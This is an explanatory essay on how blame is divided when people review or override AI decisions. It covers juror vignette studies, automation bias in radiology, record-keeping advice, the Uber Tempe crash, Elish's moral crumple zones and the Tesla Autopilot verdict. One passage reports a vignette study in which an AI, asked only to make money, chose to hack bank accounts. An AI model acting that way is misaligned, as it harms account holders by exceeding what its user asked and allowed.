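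A doctor who accepts standard advice from an AI is protected from blame in two ways, because she has followed the advice and given standard care. She loses both protections if she rejects it. When the advice is unusual, she can have only one. In 2020, accepting unusual advice was slightly safer than rejecting it, but neither choice protected her as well as accepting standard advice.

The pattern seems to come from individual jurors weighing both the AI and standard care, rather than from two camps that each cared about only one. The ratings in each version clustered around a single value, and 77 per cent of participants rated both factors as at least moderately important.

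The American replication found the same pattern, but much weaker. Matching the AI's advice was worth 0.42 points and giving the standard dose 0.29. The gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the pattern lasted, but its decline matters just as much to a doctor weighing her legal risk. Changed attitudes to AI or the new wording of the question may explain the decline.

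None of the three newer groups rated accepting unusual advice significantly differently from rejecting it. Tacconelli and colleagues call the two choices statistically equivalent, but their test counted differences of up to half a standard deviation as equivalent. In the American sample, that is about 0.8 points, more than the 0.71-point gap they found for standard advice. One choice could therefore be modestly safer than the other.

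German doctors were more lenient than either group of laypeople, and they rated accepting the unusual dose as highly as accepting the standard one. This may matter in a German court, although the doctors in the study may not have been experienced expert witnesses.

These results mean that neither accepting nor rejecting unusual advice reliably protects a doctor legally, so she might as well decide on medical grounds and write down her reasons. The ratings also apply only to cases where a patient has been harmed. A dose five times the normal one may be much more likely to cause harm, and Tobia and colleagues say that a large enough risk should outweigh any legal advantage.

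Because the patient in the study always came to harm, the advice was always good when the doctor rejected it and bad when she accepted it. Participants never judged a doctor who had rejected a dangerous recommendation and kept her patient safe, since that patient would have no reason to sue. Courts similarly see the overrides that went wrong but almost none of those that prevented harm.

In *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability*, a reply to Tobia and colleagues, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021) warn that doctors are more likely to rely on AI, even when its advice is counterintuitive, if using it protects them from liability when patients are injured. Legal scholars had previously expected the law to discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice.

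### Punishment for following bad advice

Jurors in these studies judged a doctor's competence. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) looked at deliberate selfishness instead, and used real money. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Most first read advice from GPT-4 or another person that encouraged either the selfish or the generous choice.

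Then 633 American evaluators learned what kind of advice each person had received, who or what had written it, and what the person chose. They could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish the person, and each point spent took three points from that person.

Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing people who had been selfish without any advice. They spent 4.34, about a fifth less, on those who had followed selfish advice, and 6.12, about an eighth more, on those who had ignored generous advice. Whether the advice came from AI or a person made no significant difference. For people who had followed selfish advice, the averages were 4.33 and 4.35.

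Evaluators also divided responsibility between the person and the adviser. When someone had followed selfish advice, evaluators assigned 37.8 per cent of the responsibility to the adviser if it was a human and 35.7 per cent if it was an AI. They therefore held people who followed the AI slightly more responsible, but didn't pay more to punish them.

Both this experiment and the Brown studies found that people judge someone more harshly for a bad outcome if that person ignored good advice. They differ on whether bad advice is an excuse. In this experiment, it lowered the punishment for selfishness, but in the Brown studies, an AI that also missed the bleed didn't significantly help the radiologist. This may be because advice can persuade someone to make a selfish choice, whereas an AI that finds no bleed doesn't persuade a radiologist to overlook one in quite the same way. Leib and colleagues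 could also detect much smaller differences because they had each evaluator judge all ten combinations of advice and behaviour.

### More responsibility for people who work with AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on cases much like the kiosk owner's. In total, about 1,800 people read about a two-member team that made a mistake while processing loan applications at a bank. In different versions, the team had discriminated against applicants, lent people more than they could repay, or put the wrong numbers on files. The story didn't indicate which member was at fault. One member was an employee, and the other was either another employee or an AI system.

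Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100. In some experiments they imagined being the employee, and in others they judged a stranger.

| Experiment | Point of view | Employee's share with an AI | Employee's share with a colleague | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discrimination | Own | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2: falsified finances | Stranger's | 65.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
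| 2: wrong file numbers | Stranger's | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3: loans too large | Own | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4: discrimination | Stranger's | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4: discrimination | Own | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

The effect size *d* is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

In every comparison, participants gave the employee a larger share of the responsibility when the teammate was an AI, but they didn't always hold the employee more responsible than the AI. In the first experiment, people working with an AI gave themselves slightly less than half of the responsibility.

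Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as confined to its assigned role, while the employee could have questioned or overruled it. In the second experiment, the employee's share of responsibility rose by 12.2 points, and differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 of them. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings that justified their first answer. The researchers also didn't register their hypotheses and analyses in advance, which leaves more room for chance findings, though chance alone is unlikely to produce the same result in four experiments.

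If the bank's staff think the same way, they will tend to blame the loan officer before anyone has established what went wrong, and she may blame herself too.

### When people feel less responsible

The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues seems to point the other way, because people felt less responsible for a crash when the AI left them only one action to choose. By a standard calculation from the published test result, the number of available actions explained about 36 per cent of the variation in how responsible participants felt, which is a large effect. It explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in how responsible they thought the system was.

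Participants with only one option also felt they had done less to cause the crash and understood less about it. Yet they had made better decisions in the earlier rounds, because the AI had removed the wrong answers. By removing options, a deployer could therefore improve safety but leave its reviewer feeling that the job is no longer really hers. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require a human overseer if she adds nothing to safety and has no meaningful choice.

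The two sets of results are compatible. The bank employee could, as far as anyone knew, have stopped the mistake, while the drone overseer could only accept the AI's choice or do nothing useful. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, by Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, reports that people blame a human more for an AI's mistake if the human could have taken control, even if only in theory. An override button can therefore expose a reviewer to more blame even if she lacks the time or information to use it. A juror who knows about the button but not about the five-minute target could make her a moral crumple zone, blaming her for a mistake she had little chance of preventing.

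### Why the findings seem to conflict

Studies differ on whether people blame the human or the AI more, and much of the difference comes from what the human and the AI did in each study. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants mainly blamed whichever of the two had chosen the harmful method. When a user told an AI to make money by hacking bank accounts, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user asked the AI only to make money and the AI chose to hack accounts, the ratings were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI.

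Blame also depends on who made the mistake. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked participants about crashes in cars that a human and a machine drove together. When only one of them erred, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine, but when both erred, they blamed the human more. A reviewer who approves a wrong suggestion is usually in the second situation, because the system made an error and she failed to catch it.

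How researchers ask about blame can also change the answer. Nyilasy and colleagues used a single scale, so any responsibility that participants took from the AI had to go to the employee. The hacking study used separate scales, which let participants blame both heavily. Joo tried both methods in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* reports that when AI seemed more human-like, participants tended to assign less blame to the company if they had to divide it, but not if they rated each party separately. If responsibility isn't a fixed quantity, as Baum and colleagues argue, separate scales are the better choice.

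Who appears in the story can also shift blame. When the hacking study added the AI's developer, participants judged the developer to be an important cause and the user to be less of one, but they didn't rate the AI as any less of a cause. The Brown studies asked only about the radiologist. Jurors might have judged her less harshly if they had also heard about a hospital that gave her too many scans, or a developer that hid a known weakness.

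### What to write down

A reviewer's employer can decide what evidence will exist if a jury has to judge her decision. The vignette results suggest that the employer should record her first judgment, the AI's suggestion, the system's known error rates, and the reason for her final choice.

In the invented hospital, one patient's record might show that the radiologist wrote "no collapsed lung" at 21:14, after looking at the X-ray for two minutes. At 21:16, the system showed her a flag at the top of the left lung. The record would also include the software version and the latest figures for similar patients: the system catches 90 per cent of collapsed lungs, and 40 per cent of its flags are false. At 21:19, she kept her original reading and wrote that the line the system marked was a skin fold that continued beyond the edge of the lung.

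The first entry is evidence that she made an independent judgment, which may be what the jurors gave credit for in the double-reading study. The hospital has to lock it before the AI suggestion appears, or nobody can tell whether she wrote it afterwards. The error rates have to be the ones the hospital knew that evening, because a rate calculated after the lawsuit began can't show what she had reason to believe. The hospital should also record more than one rate, since whoever chooses the rate can influence the jury.

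Her reason may matter most if she turns out to be wrong. An expert witness can look for the skin fold and say whether a competent radiologist could have made the same mistake. A note saying only "disagree with AI" would give the expert nothing to assess. But none of these experiments showed jurors a written reason, so we can only guess how one would affect them.

The hospital could also keep a tally of the radiologist's overrides and how many proved right. Suppose she rejects 97 flags in a year and follow-up shows that 95 of them were false alarms. If a jury hears only about one of the other two, it will see a radiologist who ignored a correct warning. The tally would show that she was right 98 per cent of the time when she overruled the system. That wouldn't prove she was careful with this patient, but it would help to show whether she had a habit of dismissing flags. Neither Brown study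 tested this kind of evidence.

A full record can also hurt the reviewer's case. If she first writes "collapsed lung" and then changes her answer because the system shows "clear", the file will prove that she had the right answer and gave it up. The hospital should keep that record anyway, because it is the clearest evidence of automation bias an investigator could get.

### Whether records make reviewers agree defensively

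A reviewer who knows her disagreement is recorded may accept AI suggestions to protect herself. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes Baird: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." When this leads to unnecessary tests, patients face anxiety and discomfort, and everyone pays more for health care.

The radiologist has the strongest incentive to accept the AI's result when it flags something. If she accepts a false flag, the patient may need another scan but will rarely sue. If she rejects a correct one, the Brown figures suggest that nearly three-quarters of jurors will side with the patient. She has less incentive to accept a "clear" result, because the AI's agreement gave her little protection unless jurors also heard that such results were almost always right.

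In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists look at the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions, at least a month apart, and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The radiologists had no AI the first time, but in the other three sessions they saw results that they believed came from AI systems. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of these results wrong. In one of the three sessions, the researchers said the AI results would not be saved. In the other two, they said the results would be saved, and in one of those the system also drew a box around anything suspicious.

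The table covers only the 12 X-rays with wrong results.

| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | Healthy patients sent for a scan when the AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The radiologists followed wrong results slightly more often when they thought there would be a record. The difference was statistically significant for false alarms but not for missed cancers. The analysis included only five radiologists, because a sixth had doubted the cover story. Each of the five judged eight false alarms per session, so the difference of 5.5 percentage points amounted to only about two of their 40 decisions.

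Missed cancers rose from 2.7 to 26.7 per cent even when the radiologists believed that nobody would keep the AI's results, and this was most of the total increase. Automation bias was therefore a much bigger problem in this experiment than fear of the AI's results being kept on record. However, the radiologists knew it was research and that no patient could sue them, so the tendency to agree with the AI for legal protection may be stronger in real practice.

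The worry is plausible, but the evidence for it is too thin to justify deleting the AI's results. Deletion would prevent investigators from finding out what the reviewer saw, and the EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs. *Radiologist burnout*, a review of the pressures on radiologists, reports that some hospitals already store AI findings permanently with the images.

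A better response is to document agreement with the AI as thoroughly as disagreement. If the file contains the first reading and a reason for every decision, a radiologist can't avoid scrutiny by clicking "accept". The box in the experiment may also help. Missed cancers fell from 33.0 to 20.7 per cent when it was used, perhaps because the radiologists spent less effort searching flagged X-rays and had more attention left for the others. But the session with the box always came last, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

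The hospital can use the errors it already plants to check whether radiologists are agreeing with the AI defensively. If they accept more planted false flags after the hospital starts storing their reasons, the new record is probably making them defensive. The hospital should then look at how managers and lawyers have been using the record.

### From vignettes to verdicts

Vignettes are better at showing which details matter than at predicting how often patients will win. Participants in these studies read about a page of text, alone, and answered within minutes. In a real trial, each side would present expert witnesses, and the patient's lawyer would probably show the scan on a screen and point to the bleed. *Intimate partner rape*, a study of mock jurors in a very different kind of case, cites research in which people assigned blame differently after watching a video than after reading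 a vignette. Participants also know that their answers won't damage a doctor's career or leave a disabled patient without money.

The participants didn't deliberate either. *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence*, another mock-juror study, reports that at most 15 per cent of jurors change their minds during deliberation. If that is also true of malpractice trials, first impressions largely decide the verdict, and a jury could magnify the AI's effect on them. Suppose twelve jurors form their opinions independently, and each has a 56.3 per cent chance of siding with the patient, as in the bleed case without AI. The patient then starts with a majority on about 56 per cent of juries. If each juror's chance rises to 72.9 per cent, as it did when the AI flagged the bleed, that share rises to about 92 per cent. Real jurors hear the same witnesses and often have to reach a unanimous or near-unanimous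 verdict, so these figures are only an illustration. But they show that a 17-point shift among individual jurors could change far more than 17 per cent of verdicts.

Participants also judged only part of what a court would have to decide. In the Brown studies, they judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and Tacconelli and colleagues told participants to assume that the treatment had caused the harm. A patient who sues also has to prove causation. In England, a judge normally decides such cases without a jury.

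Most malpractice claims settle before trial, so the vignettes may influence negotiations more than verdicts. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the double-reading study, says the results can help a hospital decide whether to settle after an error. A hospital's lawyer who learns that the radiologist overruled a correct flag after a single reading may advise a higher offer.

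## Establishing responsibility after an accident in testing

After an accident, investigators first have to find out what happened, and an automated test car records much of the evidence. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle.

The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel and had to take over if the system made a mistake. She didn't approve the car's actions in advance, so her job resembled after-the-fact review, except that she had only seconds to correct an error.

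The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent more of them and doesn't assign blame.

### The last six seconds

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph.

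| Seconds before impact | What the system did | What Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object that would stay still | Kept looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Kept looking down |
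| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, and then predicted that it would travel along the next lane | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
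| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when Vasquez took over | Turned the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

Each time the system changed its classification of an object, it discarded the record of where the object had been, so it kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as something new. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, because it trained its safety drivers to expect it, and drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians.

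Uber had limited emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required braking beyond a set limit, the system waited one second to check the hazard or let the driver take over. It didn't alert the driver during that second. If braking within the limit could then prevent the collision, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

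The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its system was driving. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With the standard braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

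### What Vasquez could have done

Records from a video service showed that Vasquez's account was streaming a television show from 9:16 p.m. until 9:59, a minute after the crash. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds.

She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let her record unusual events, but its log showed that she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes. Her lawyers later said instead that she was looking at work messages on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her, but she wasn't watching the road on either account.

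The car's camera recorded less than a person would have seen. In the video, Herzberg emerges from the dark only about two seconds before the impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. Four days after the crash, police returned at the same time of night with an officer dressed in similar clothes and holding a bicycle. The officer driving the car could see the stand-in from 637 feet away.

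The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, 243 feet from where it hit Herzberg. The NTSB calculates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding. The lower figure seems cautious. It comes from subtracting the 2.1 seconds a full stop takes from the 3.9 seconds available, but a braking car covers less ground each second. At the braking rate police measured, the car could stop from 44 mph in about 70 feet, so a driver could have started braking as late as 2.7 seconds after the bend.

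### How Uber staffed and supervised its drivers

When Vasquez started training, each test car carried two people. One watched the road and the other recorded anything unusual on a laptop. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to the driver, who recorded events on a tablet instead. The change let Uber put more cars on the road. General Motors' self-driving company, Cruise, still used two people, as Fortune (2019) reported.

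Uber had removed the second person, who might have noticed Herzberg or told Vasquez to put her phone away. It had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely checked the footage unless someone reported a problem. It still caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at footage of Vasquez, who received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

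Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no formal safety plan. The unit's head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also its safety manager.

### The NTSB's findings and the criminal charges

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the system. It listed three contributing failures by Uber: poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of drivers, and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that usually works. It also named Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, which drugs may have affected, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

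Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, added that the crash wasn't an accident, because everything except its time and place was predictable.

The local prosecutor's office, in Maricopa County, had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because of the conflict of interest. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019), the Yavapai County attorney, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons. Arizona courts can convict a company if its senior managers recklessly tolerated the criminal conduct, so a charge was possible in principle. Without Polk's reasons, it is unclear whether she thought the evidence was too weak or the law didn't cover the case.

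Polk returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver could have seen. On 15 September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family long before the charge, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in an Arizona law journal.

In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The court could reduce the conviction from a felony to a misdemeanor if she completed probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was only a matter of time.

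The NTSB can cite a company's lack of a safety department as part of an accident's cause, but prosecutors need a crime they can prove against a particular person or company. This difference may explain why they charged Vasquez but not Uber, even though the NTSB found failures by both.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses Tempe as an example. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people who designed and managed it. Elish writes about how the public and press assign blame, mostly in the United States, rather than about legal liability.

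Her first historical case is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Workers had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, which blocked the backup supply, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct gauge of the cooling water. Readings from another tank misled them into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

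Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they were acting on wrong information. The plant's managers had also put up with a recurring blockage for weeks rather than shut down the reactor, and had encouraged shortcuts in testing the valves.

In her second case, Air France Flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The angle then became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The plane hit the sea less than five minutes after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

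News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had started replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, so they had little practice recovering from a stall by hand.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. By the time the story became public, investigators had spent months on it and traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed a computer error. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly just after a highly publicised accident, when reporters know who was at the controls but not yet how the system worked.

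In the first days after the Tempe crash, television channels repeatedly showed the video of the driver, Vasquez, looking down and then gasping. The city's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, and didn't rule out charges against Vasquez.

### Whether Vasquez was to blame

The best objection to using Elish's idea here is that Vasquez broke a duty she was able to keep. The operators at Three Mile Island misread their instruments while trying to do their jobs. Vasquez had a clear view, working brakes and enough time, and she knew that Uber banned phones. If she had been watching the road, Herzberg would probably have lived. Calling her a crumple zone could make it sound as if someone had merely pinned the blame on her.

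Elish wrote before the NTSB published its final report, when it was still possible that Vasquez had been looking at the tablet as part of her job. The tablet's log has since ruled that out.

A defender of Elish could reply that Vasquez lacked self-control in Sterz and colleagues' sense, because almost anyone's mind would wander in such an uneventful job. The NTSB partly supports this, calling people "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures and treating her long distraction as a typical effect of complacency. She had already completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

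The show started about three minutes before the car reached a public road. She had arranged to have something else to watch, rather than losing focus after half an hour of boredom. Complacency from earlier trips may explain why she thought this was safe, but it doesn't excuse her.

The objection refutes the claim that Vasquez was blameless, but it is a much weaker defense of Uber. If Uber had left Volvo's automatic braking on, Herzberg would probably have lived even with Vasquez watching television. Regular checks of the footage would very likely have caught a driver who looked down a third of the time. By the 1/(*N* + 1) formula described earlier, Vasquez and Uber would both score 1, because either one alone could probably have prevented the death.

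Uber's responsibility is clearer if we suppose that Vasquez had looked down for three seconds to record an event on the tablet, as Uber required. The software would have behaved the same way, she might have had too little time to stop, and Herzberg could still have died. Blaming Vasquez for following Uber's instructions would then have been a plain case of a moral crumple zone, because Uber had built a test in which even a careful driver's brief glance away could be fatal.

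Prosecutors had good grounds for charging Vasquez. Elish's argument helps explain why the public heard so much about her phone and so little, at first, about Uber's decision to leave her alone in the car. Her guilt doesn't reduce Uber's responsibility for that decision.

### How a jury divided the fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*

A civil jury can assign each party a percentage of the fault, which criminal charges can't do. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) describes a crash on 25 April 2019, when George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and had bent down to look for his phone. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

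In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla, and set compensation at $129 million. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla owed about $43 million of this. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing its total to $243 million. Under the EU's revised product liability rules, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe the victims full compensation.

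McGee and Vasquez both took their eyes off the road, but Vasquez was an Uber employee, while McGee was a Tesla customer. Uber trained Vasquez, chose her route, set her hours, could watch her on camera, and put her in the car because its system was unfinished. No manager was checking on McGee, and his expectations of Autopilot depended partly on how Tesla had described it. The NTSB warned in its Tempe report that names like "Autopilot" can confuse the public about what a car can do.

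A manufacturer therefore has to supervise its customers mostly through the product's design. It can make the car check that the driver is watching, and it can stop the system from working on unsuitable roads. The victims argued that Tesla had done too little of both. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The jury's split of the blame suggests that it accepted much of Tesla's argument about McGee but did not think this cleared Tesla.

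Fortune (2025) reported that carmakers feared future juries would blame them even when drivers were reckless. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argued that the $200 million in punitive damages had no legal basis, partly because the jury had found the driver mainly responsible. That point is weak on its own, because the jury's percentages of fault divide the compensation. Punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla itself behaved, even if the driver behaved worse.

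The size of the award is a more serious issue. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技. The limit would be just under $130 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, but the punitive damages would already be within the limit if it counted the whole $129 million. The electric-vehicle news site Electrek objects that a limit would weaken one of the few ways to make Tesla pay for overselling its systems.

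The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending, and its latest entry is dated 9 July. The Chamber argues that the law shouldn't require carmakers to adopt features that aren't yet industry standard. If the court agrees, carmakers will have less reason to build in better checks on drivers.

### When nobody is in the driver's seat

Under California's vehicle code, the operator of an autonomous car is the person in the driver's seat, even when software is driving. If the seat is empty, the operator is whoever causes the technology to engage. Despite this definition, police in San Bruno had nobody to ticket when they stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn in September 2025.

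Since 1 July 2026, a state law passed in 2024 has let police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to a company when its car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself. The notice is not a fine and serves mainly as evidence for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict the company's operations or suspend its permit.

Sending notices of traffic violations to the company puts responsibility on a party that can fix the problem. A ticket may make one human driver more careful, but a company can correct the same mistake in every car it runs. Police see only some of the violations, so regulators would need the companies' records to know how often the cars break the law.

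People can still be blamed for a crash when the car has no driver. Many driverless services have remote staff who advise cars that get stuck, and a staff member who has to advise too many cars at once could end up in Vasquez's position. Elish also points to other drivers, whom Google blamed for nearly every collision in its reports on its early test cars. Many of them had hit the Google car from behind, and Elish suggests that some may have misjudged a car that behaved unusually cautiously.

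A company with no driver to blame may also be tempted to control the evidence. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, and then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

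### How to investigate a failure

The invented hospital can adapt the NTSB's approach to investigate the case of the man who went home with a collapsed lung. One team should establish the facts before anyone else considers discipline or compensation. People are more likely to admit mistakes to investigators who aren't deciding whether to punish them, and a team that starts by looking for a culprit will probably stop investigating once it has blamed the radiologist.

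Investigators should first preserve the logs, within hours if possible. They need the records that the trial agreement requires both sides to keep, along with the queue of other cases waiting that evening. Someone outside the team that runs the system should make the copy. In Tempe, the tablet's log showed that Vasquez's account of what she had been doing was inaccurate. Uber's policy also required a drug test, but her supervisor came to the scene and didn't ask for one. A police expert saw no signs of impairment, but a test would have left less room for doubt.

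Next, the investigators should reconstruct what the radiologist could have known and done in the time she had. Everyone now knows that the lung had collapsed, so the sign on the X-ray will look more obvious than it did that evening. They can correct for this by mixing the X-ray into a batch of ordinary ones and showing them to ten radiologists who don't know the case, with the same suggestions and the same time limit. If nine notice the collapsed lung, the radiologist on duty probably fell short, but if only two do, the hospital was relying on a check that rarely works. The police in Tempe did something similar when they went back to the scene at night with a stand-in. Without that test, the dark video might have persuaded people that nobody could have stopped in time.

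The investigators should then look at staffing and targets. They need to know how many X-rays the radiologist had that hour, who set the limit, whether anyone had complained, and how her colleagues usually work. Suppose the log shows that she spent twelve seconds on the X-ray. She has to explain that if her colleagues normally spend two minutes, but her managers have to explain it if everyone works that fast. Uber had a warning of this kind when it caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rules, but it dealt with them one at a time and kept sending drivers out alone.

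Finally, the investigators should trace the decision to deploy the system in that form. They should be able to find most of what they need in the hospital's signed record of each reduction in review. For Tempe, they would ask who decided that one driver was enough, who accepted the loss of Volvo's emergency braking, and whether anyone tested the two changes together. Either change might have been tolerable alone, but the combination made Herzberg's safety depend almost entirely on one person's attention.

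Changes a company makes after an accident can help establish responsibility, although American courts generally don't accept them as proof of negligence. When Uber resumed testing nine months after its accident, it had put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away. It had also moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's braking system could stay on. An investigator should ask why Uber hadn't changed the frequency before the cars went onto public roads.
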